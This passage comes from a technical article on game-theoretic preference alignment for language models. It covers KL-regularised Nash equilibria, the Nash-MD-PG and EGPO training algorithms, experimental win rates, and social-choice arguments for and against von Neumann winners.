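Here KL(π‖μ) is the average of ln(π(y)/μ(y)) over the responses y that π writes. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers on this game use probabilities instead of margins, so their penalties have to be doubled to fit this formula.)

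Ye and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the trained model less likely to exploit the preference model's errors on unusual responses, and it keeps the trained model random if the reference model is also random.

#### Why there is only one equilibrium

A table of margins can have infinitely many von Neumann winners, but Munos and colleagues prove that adding a penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Its existence follows from Sion's extension of the minimax theorem, and the proof of uniqueness is short.

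At most one model can be unbeaten in the game with the penalty. Suppose two different models π₁ and π₂ were both unbeaten. They would tie with each other, so π₁ and π₂ would both score zero against π₂, which is the highest score any model can get against it. A model that averages their response probabilities would have a margin against π₂ equal to the average of their margins, because margins are linear. But its penalty would be strictly smaller than the average of their penalties, because KL divergence is strictly convex. The averaged model would therefore beat π₂, which contradicts the assumption that π₂ is unbeaten.

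In the earlier example of two raters with opposite rankings, every mixture is unbeaten without the penalty. Adding the penalty leaves the reference model as the only equilibrium.

#### What the penalty costs

The equilibrium π* is unbeaten in the game with the penalty, so M_τ(π*, π) is at least zero for every model π. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

M(π*, π) ≥ τ KL(π*‖μ) − τ KL(π‖μ) ≥ −τ KL(π‖μ)

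The second step holds because KL divergence is never negative. The equilibrium policy can therefore lose to π by at most τ times π's divergence from the reference policy.

To see how large the loss is, one can solve for the equilibrium, which is the best response to itself:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(M(y, π*)/τ)

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe this as the fixed point that all methods of this kind pursue. For the three responses above, with a reference model that gives each of them a third, the solutions are:

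| τ | A | B | C | Exploitability | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.046 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 27% | 24% | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The limit in the last column is τ ln 3, because a model that always gives the same response has a divergence of ln 3 from this reference. The actual loss is well below the limit.

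For real language models, the bound is often too weak to be useful. Suppose an opponent always gives the same 100-token response, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/2. The divergence is 100 ln 2, or about 69. Munos and colleagues use a τ equal to 0.016 on the margin scale, so the bound only limits the equilibrium's losing margin to 1.1, which is no help because no margin can exceed 1. The divergence can be large even between related models. Ye and colleagues measured an average of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma. Also, if the reference model never gives some response, the equilibrium never gives it either, however many raters would prefer it.

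### One training update

The practical algorithm by Munos and colleagues is called Nash-MD-PG, for mirror descent and policy gradient. Each update has six steps:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Let the current model π write a response y.
3. Let an opponent write a response y'. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference model.
4. Ask the preference model for the margin M(y, y').
5. Calculate the score M(y, y') − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)).
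6. Adjust the model's parameters to make y more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the score.

For example, suppose the preference model gives y an 80% chance of winning, so the margin is 0.6. If ln(π(y)/μ(y)) is 10 and τ is 0.016, the penalty is 0.16 and the score is 0.44, so y becomes more likely. If the logarithm is 50, the penalty is 0.8 and the score is −0.2, so y becomes less likely even though it usually wins.

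The blend in step 3 multiplies the two models' probabilities, π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β, and rescales the result, whereas a mixed policy would draw one of the two models. With β = 0, the model plays against itself, and with β = 1, it plays against the reference. Calculating the blend exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so the program blends the two models one token at a time, which gives a slightly different distribution.

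The convergence proof covers Nash-MD, an idealised version of the method that updates the probability of every response exactly. After T updates, the divergence of the equilibrium from the latest model is at most 32/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.016, this bound is about 12.5 after the 10,000 updates used in the experiments, and it falls to 0.1 only after more than a million. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not show that 10,000 updates are enough.

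### Getting the latest model to converge

In most self-play methods, only the average policy is guaranteed to converge, while the latest one may keep cycling. Averaging takes a lot of storage for language models, because a developer would have to keep many versions of a model with billions of parameters. Nash-MD doesn't need averaging, because its convergence proof applies to the latest model. The analysis by Lang and colleagues, who extended the game to whole conversations in 2024, also avoids averaging.

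Later work made convergence faster. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, split each update in two. Let ℓ(y) be the logarithm of the model's probability for y, up to a constant. The first half is a preview:

ℓ_preview(y) = (1 − ητ)ℓ_t(y) + ητ ln μ(y) + ηM(y, π_t)

The second half returns to the starting point ℓ_t and makes the same update, but with the preview model as the opponent:

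ℓ_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ)ℓ_t(y) + ητ ln μ(y) + ηM(y, π_preview)

The preview dampens the cycling. If the current model favours A, an ordinary update moves towards C, which beats A. The preview has already moved towards C, so the real update also moves partly towards B, which beats C.

With exact margins, the bound on the latest model's distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each update. With noisy margins, it shrinks at the same rate until it reaches a level that depends on the noise. Zhou and colleagues show that each half of an update can be done as a single gradient step, while Nash-MD requires solving a smaller optimisation problem before every update, which programs usually solve only roughly.

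The guarantee is still weak in practice because the permitted learning rate η falls as the number of possible responses rises. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.02, it takes about 200,000 updates to reduce the bound by a factor of 2.7. With 10⁵¹⁰ responses, the guaranteed speed is too slow to be useful.

#### Exploration and uncertain preferences

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, identify a different obstacle, which is that a model in training only gets feedback on responses it already tends to write. If the reference model almost never writes some excellent response, training may never reveal that the response beats the current model. The paper constructs a game in which a standard method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/τ. At τ = 0.016, the method would fail at least half the time with fewer than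 about 4.6 trillion samples. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small τ, which makes the equilibrium harder to beat, can also make it harder to find. The paper's solution is to add a second model that searches poorly explored parts of the game for opponents.

Two other papers from 2026 change the goal. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, look for a model that does well against the worst table of preferences close to the estimated one. In five of six set-ups, outside language models acting as judges preferred their models' summaries to those of Nash-MD. But their convergence proof covers only the average of the policies. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average margin with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, because a good average can hide consistent failures on some prompts or for some raters. The equilibrium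 is still unique, and in their experiments safety improved without a significant drop in the ordinary win rate.

### Experiments

Three experiments give an idea of the size of the gains:

| Task | Trained model | Opponent | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | Initial model | PaLM 2 Large | 98% |
| | | RLHF | | 60% |
| | | Self-play | | 59% |
| Teaching dialogues | Multi-turn method | Initial model | Gemini Ultra | 96% |
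| | | Multi-turn RLHF | | 86% |
| Safety questions | EGPO | Reference model | Gemma preference model | 77% |
| | | Nash-MD | | 53–56% |

#### Summaries

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The judge compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models, so each win rate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The judge was a different and much larger model than the preference model used in training, which makes it less likely that the winner won merely by exploiting the preference model's errors.

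A model trained only against the initial model (β = 1) beat it 94% of the time but won 15% of comparisons with RLHF. A model that does well against one fixed opponent can therefore still lose to others. The advantage of Nash-MD-PG over RLHF is less certain, because the preference model was slightly more accurate than the reward model, at 78% against 76%. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend to show that either approach is superior.

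#### Whole conversations

Lang and colleagues trained a teacher model to explain a topic to a simulated student. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the results by comparing whole conversations. The 3-billion-parameter teacher in the table beat a teacher trained with multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time, and a 770-million-parameter version did so 71% of the time.

Training on single turns was much less successful. When raters compared individual replies, a teacher trained with Nash-MD won only 37% of comparisons against one trained with RLHF, according to a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL. Lang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to judge a reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, and that Nash-MD followed the inaccurate judgements further than RLHF did.

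#### Safety questions

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety questions. Their method beat magnetic preference optimization, a strong competitor, but only in 51–53% of comparisons. The same preference model that supplied the training signal judged these comparisons, so the results show how well each method optimised that model, not what people would prefer.

The implementation mattered more than the method. Zhou and colleagues' own version of Nash-MD beat a standard implementation of Nash-MD-PG about 71% of the time, a much larger gap than the one between EGPO and their Nash-MD.

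### Do the models learn an unbeaten mixture?

High win rates do not show that training has found an unbeaten mixture under cyclic preferences. In the summary experiment, the model with β = 0.125 beat each of the other 13 models, so it was a Condorcet winner among them. EGPO also beat every rival in its experiment. Both results could have occurred even if the judges had ranked all responses on a single scale.

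Zhou and colleagues describe their preference model as non-transitive. Nash-MD had a slightly higher win rate against the reference model than magnetic preference optimization did, but it lost when the two methods were compared directly. Both methods beat the reference, though, so the three models do not form a cycle. The result shows only that win rates against a single opponent do not reliably rank models.

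The methods can also do well when preferences are not circular. Lang and colleagues trained a model to sell cars, with a reward based on the sale price, which ranks all conversations consistently. Their method, using a learned preference model, averaged a reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF with a learned reward model. The advantage must have come from something other than circular preferences between conversations, such as a more accurate model of the comparisons.

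The best evidence that these methods find an equilibrium comes from small games in which researchers can calculate exploitability. In Swamy and colleagues' three-option experiment, self-play matched the exact optimal mixture. Zhou and colleagues ran several methods on small tables of preferences and measured how far each was from the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. With exact updates, EGPO's gap shrank by a steady factor, as their theorem predicts. Nash-MD levelled off at a larger gap, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when the penalty was large.

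A developer could run a similar test on a language model, starting with prompts whose responses form cycles. Pásztor and colleagues found cycles among 20 responses for more than half of their prompts. For each such prompt, the developer can build the table of margins, calculate the equilibrium for the 20 responses with the same τ, and compare it with the trained model's probabilities for them, rescaled to add up to 1. The two may differ if the model often writes other responses, since these also affect the equilibrium. The developer should therefore estimate the model's exploitability too, by training a new opponent against it as described in the previous section.

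## Deciding whether an unbeaten mixture is the right goal

If one policy beats all the others, it is the von Neumann winner. Otherwise, a designer could use several other rules to choose from a table of margins, and needs a reason to prefer the von Neumann winner over what those rules would choose.

### Copies of the same policy

The Copeland rule picks the policy that beats the most other policies. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest average margin against all policies. Adding a copy of an existing policy can change which policy either rule picks.

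Consider again the three groups of raters with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Now add a copy of A, which ties with A and has the same margins against B and C:

| | Total margin before | Total margin after | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Copy of A** | – | 0.1 | – | 1 |
| **B** | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
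| **C** | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding a copy of A changes the Borda winner from B to a tie between A and its copy, because B now loses to both. Under the Copeland rule, a three-way tie becomes a win for C. The von Neumann winner still gives B 20% and C 30%, and A and its copy share the remaining 50%.

Copies are common in reinforcement learning because many settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same behaviour. The problem also affects RLHF. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF picks the Borda winner when nothing keeps the model close to its reference model. Its choice can therefore depend on how many near-identical responses the training data contain.

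In practice the rules often agree. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million tables of margins between search-engine rankings, and in more than 99.9% of them the optimal mixture included at least one Copeland winner. But they give a table of five policies in which one policy wins under both Copeland and Borda but has no weight in the optimal mixture. That policy beats three of its rivals and loses to the fourth by 0.5.

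### The consistency axioms

Brandl and colleagues give a more general argument. They prove that choosing the von Neumann winner is the only rule that meets two requirements and some basic conditions.

The first requirement is population-consistency, which means that if two separate groups of raters would each accept the same mixture, the combined group must accept it too. The von Neumann winner meets this requirement because the combined group's margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so a mixture with no negative margin in either group has none in the combined group.

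The second is composition-consistency, which applies when every rater ranks the variants of a response next to each other. Replacing the response with these variants must not change the probability of any other response. The variants must also divide the original probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. In the example above, C has a probability of 30%. If we replace C with two variants and most raters prefer the first, the first gets the whole 30%. If we replace C with three variants that form a cycle with equal margins, each gets 10%.

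Together, the requirements stop an organiser from changing the result by splitting the raters into groups or adding variants of a response. Borda's rule meets only the first requirement, as does random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and chooses that rater's favourite. Random dictatorship fails the second because only raters who rank some variant of C first influence which variant wins. Cubing every margin before solving the game gives a rule that meets only the second. No rule that names a set of winners without assigning probabilities can meet both.

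*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to a finite number of raters. Its basic conditions are mild. For example, duplicating every rater must not change the result, and it must be possible to break any tie by adding one rater. However, the theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible responses. With a finite supply of five or more, other rules also qualify, although the mixtures they choose are still approximately unbeaten.

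The axioms describe how choices should be consistent when the raters or the options change. Most objections to the von Neumann winner are about how good the chosen policy is for people, which the axioms don't measure.

### When a rival can see the draw

The guarantee holds only if rivals don't know which policy the agent drew. In the dice game, a rival who sees which die the agent drew beats the optimal mixture by 102/468 on average, or about 0.22. An agent that always throws A would lose by only 0.17. The mixture is therefore the right choice unless rivals can see the draw before they choose.

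Users of a language model can often read an answer and then ask for a better one. Pásztor and colleagues design a training method for this, in which a "leader" writes the first answer and a "follower" reads it and writes an improved one. Without penalties for drifting from a reference model, the leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the answer before replying. The leader therefore picks the answer that loses by the least. For the three groups of raters, A loses to C by 0.2, B loses to A by 0.3, and C loses to B by 0.5, so the leader picks A. The follower replaces any answer with the one that beats it.

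This can help a user whose taste differs from the average. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and the leader picks its answer at random. The user then has a 67% chance of seeing their favourite within two answers and is certain to see it within three. With independent draws from the optimal mixture, the chances are 56% and 70%. But a model that only avoided repeating itself would do as well here, so the example is not strong evidence for a trained follower.

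The experiments are better evidence. Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model with 0.5 billion parameters and used a preference model as the judge. The leader tied with Nash-MD-PG, the method from the previous section, while the follower beat it in 59% of comparisons. Using the follower means generating a second answer, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When Nash-MD-PG revised its own answers, the new ones won only 49% of the time.

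With a larger model, the follower raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 35% to 45%, but its accuracy on a test of precise instructions, such as length limits, was 62%, compared with the leader's 72%. So a second answer that people prefer may follow the request less faithfully.

#### A less pessimistic alternative

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that guarding against the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. Their method also revises answers, but it doesn't involve an opponent. It replaces a response x with a response y with probability proportional to

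μ(y) exp(M(y, x)/τ)

where μ is the reference model and τ sets how closely the method stays to it. After many revisions, the probabilities of the responses settle down to fixed values.

Koriyama and Liang prove that these values nearly match the equilibrium of the game with a penalty when preferences are close to differences in reward. For the three groups of raters and an even reference model, the results are:

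| τ | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equilibrium | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | Repeated revision | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 0.1 | Equilibrium | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.1 | Repeated revision | 36% | 33% | 31% |

As τ falls further, repeated revision moves around the cycle and gives each response a third of the probability, whatever the margins are. At τ = 0.1, its exploitability is 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the equilibrium. Repeated revision is simple, but when cycles are strong it protects less well against rivals than the equilibrium does.

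### Frequent small wins and rare disasters

A margin that only counts wins ignores how much each win matters. Suppose a fast driving policy arrives a minute earlier than a careful one on 95% of trips and crashes on the other 5%. The fast policy's margin is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so it is the Condorcet winner.

Fishburn's theory offers a reply, because its margins can also measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Gilbert and colleagues use this more general form for their learning algorithm. If saving a minute counts for 0.01 and avoiding a crash counts for 1, the choice changes:

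| Margin measures | Minute saved | Crash | Fast policy's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 1 | −1 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Strength of preference | 0.01 | −1 | 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.04 |

The careful policy wins whenever a crash matters more than 19 times as much as a minute.

An optimal mixture still exists with such margins. A designer can also choose a compromise between counting wins and maximising expected reward. For example, taking the signed square root of each difference in reward gives large differences more weight than small ones, but less weight than expected reward gives them. This makes cycles possible again.

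The disadvantage is that someone has to supply the strengths. Choosing 0.01 for a minute and 1 for a crash is much like choosing the penalty for dropping out of the race, a choice that pairwise comparisons were supposed to avoid.

#### How much average welfare can be lost

If raters are less reliable when two responses are close in quality, win rates already contain some information about strength. Gölz and colleagues study how far this information goes. In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and prefers x to y with probability

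1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how reliably users choose the better response. At β = 5, a user prefers a response worth 1 to a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but prefers one worth 0.1 to one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a method as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. For large β, the results are:

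| Method | No limit on drift from the reference | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β |

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

and without a limit on drift, the von Neumann winner achieves exactly this. At β = 5 the value is 2.53, so the guarantee is only 39% of the highest possible average utility.

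A small example comes close to this limit. Suppose 81% of users get a utility of 0.1 from response X and 0 from Y, while the other 19% get 0 from X and 1 from Y. If the first group prefers X with probability 0.622 and the second with probability 0.007, X wins 0.81 × 0.622 + 0.19 × 0.007, or 50.5%, of comparisons. The von Neumann winner therefore always gives X, and RLHF also chooses X, although X's average utility is 0.081 and Y's is 0.19.

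This is a strong argument for Nash learning over RLHF, especially since real training does limit drift, but a weaker argument that the von Neumann winner is good for users. As raters become more decisive, their choices carry less information about how strongly they prefer one response to another, and the worst-case loss grows without limit. The results are also worst cases for a single prompt, so the loss in a typical population could be much smaller.

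### Majorities and minorities

The von Neumann winner guarantees winning at least half of all comparisons, which is the most any policy can guarantee, because a rival can always copy it. A more serious concern than the size of this guarantee is that the policy can ignore a minority's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% prefer another, it always gives the first, and the minority never gets its choice.

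Nash learning always chooses a single response when that response beats all the others, as one does here. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences because its solution is often a mixture, but that argument does not apply in this case. Random dictatorship would choose the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. Allan Gibbard's 1977 work implies that it is also the only rule that never rewards a rater for lying and never picks a response that everyone ranks below some other. Choosing the von Neumann winner protects against such lies only when there is a Condorcet winner.

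*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines whether a different payoff, such as another function of the probability that one response beats another, could help. With many such functions, as with ordinary margins, the solution stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside it. But no smooth function makes the solution match the population's preferences exactly, so a developer who wants proportional representation needs another approach.

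The choice of function still affects the weights. For the three groups of raters, ordinary margins give A, B and C weights of 50%, 20% and 30%. Using only the sign of each margin gives all three a weight of one third, and cubing the margins gives 78%, 5% and 17%.

#### A higher ranking can mean a lower probability

In a cycle of three, A's weight falls when A beats B by more, so a response can lose probability by rising in the rankings. Suppose some raters initially rank B first, A second and C third, and then decide that A is better than B:

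| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with A, B, C | 30% | 40% |
| Raters with B, A, C | 10% | 0% |
| Raters with B, C, A | 35% | 35% |
| Raters with C, A, B | 25% | 25% |
| **Weight of A** | **62.5%** | **50%** |
| **Weight of B** | **25%** | **20%** |
| **Weight of C** | **12.5%** | **30%** |

A has moved up in some rankings and hasn't moved down in any. If the weights had stayed the same, A would now beat the mixture by 0.05. Putting more weight on C, which beats A, restores the tie between them.

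A policy's weight therefore does not measure its quality. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses only the list of policies with positive weight and treats it as a set of winners for a given prompt or task. This suits a developer who wants a shortlist of models, but the developer still has to choose from the list, and any fixed choice may lose to another model on it.

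### Deciding by lot

People may object when chance decides how a system treats them. Two patients with the same symptoms, for example, might receive different advice. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think it could suit coworkers choosing where to have lunch each day. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many decisions, but a cautious person might reasonably prefer a certain outcome for a single important one.

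The von Neumann winner puts all its weight on the Condorcet winner when there is one, and it usually mixes few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which an average of fewer than four had positive weight, whereas random dictatorship gives weight to almost every option.

Some decisions don't need a lottery, because the weights can be shares of time or money. A radio station could play three kinds of music for 50%, 20% and 30% of the day. When a decision can't be divided, avoiding a lottery also has a drawback. If half the raters prefer one option and half the other, any fixed choice favours one side for no good reason.

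### Keeping several criteria separate

A single overall comparison can hide a conflict between criteria. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) describes a comfortable driving policy that 60% of people prefer to a fast one. The comfortable policy is the von Neumann winner, yet most people prefer an equal mixture of the two to either policy alone. This could not happen if margins were linear, because the mixture's margin against the comfortable policy would be −0.1, the average of 0 (the comfortable policy against itself) and −0.2 (the fast policy against the comfortable one).

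Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask raters about each criterion separately and assume linearity only within each one. The designer specifies a set of acceptable results, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose worst result is closest to this set.

Suppose the comfortable policy beats the fast one in 70% of comparisons on comfort, and the fast one wins 70% on speed. Against the comfortable policy, an equal mixture of the two wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40% on comfort and 60% on speed. Against the fast policy, it wins 60% on comfort and 40% on speed. The mixture therefore meets the target, while each policy alone wins 30% against the other on its weaker criterion.

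In a study of simulated driving, 50 people compared five policies, and policy C was the von Neumann winner. Bhatia and colleagues then calculated Blackwell winners for two sets of acceptable results that they had fixed in advance. Of 41 new participants, 66% preferred one of these mixtures to C, but 71% preferred C to the other mixture. The result depends heavily on which set the designer chooses. The evidence for the mixture that beat C is also modest, with a p-value of 0.03 before correcting for the two tests.

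The study doesn't rule out linear margins for mixed policies as defined here. The car drew a new policy every 18 time steps, and two of the three test roads took 80 steps, so participants often saw several policies in one trip. Such a trip is a new behaviour, and people may like it better than any of the policies it combines. If the car drew one policy per trip and people compared single trips, linearity would follow from the definition of the average margin. A designer who wants the blended behaviour can add it to the table as another policy.
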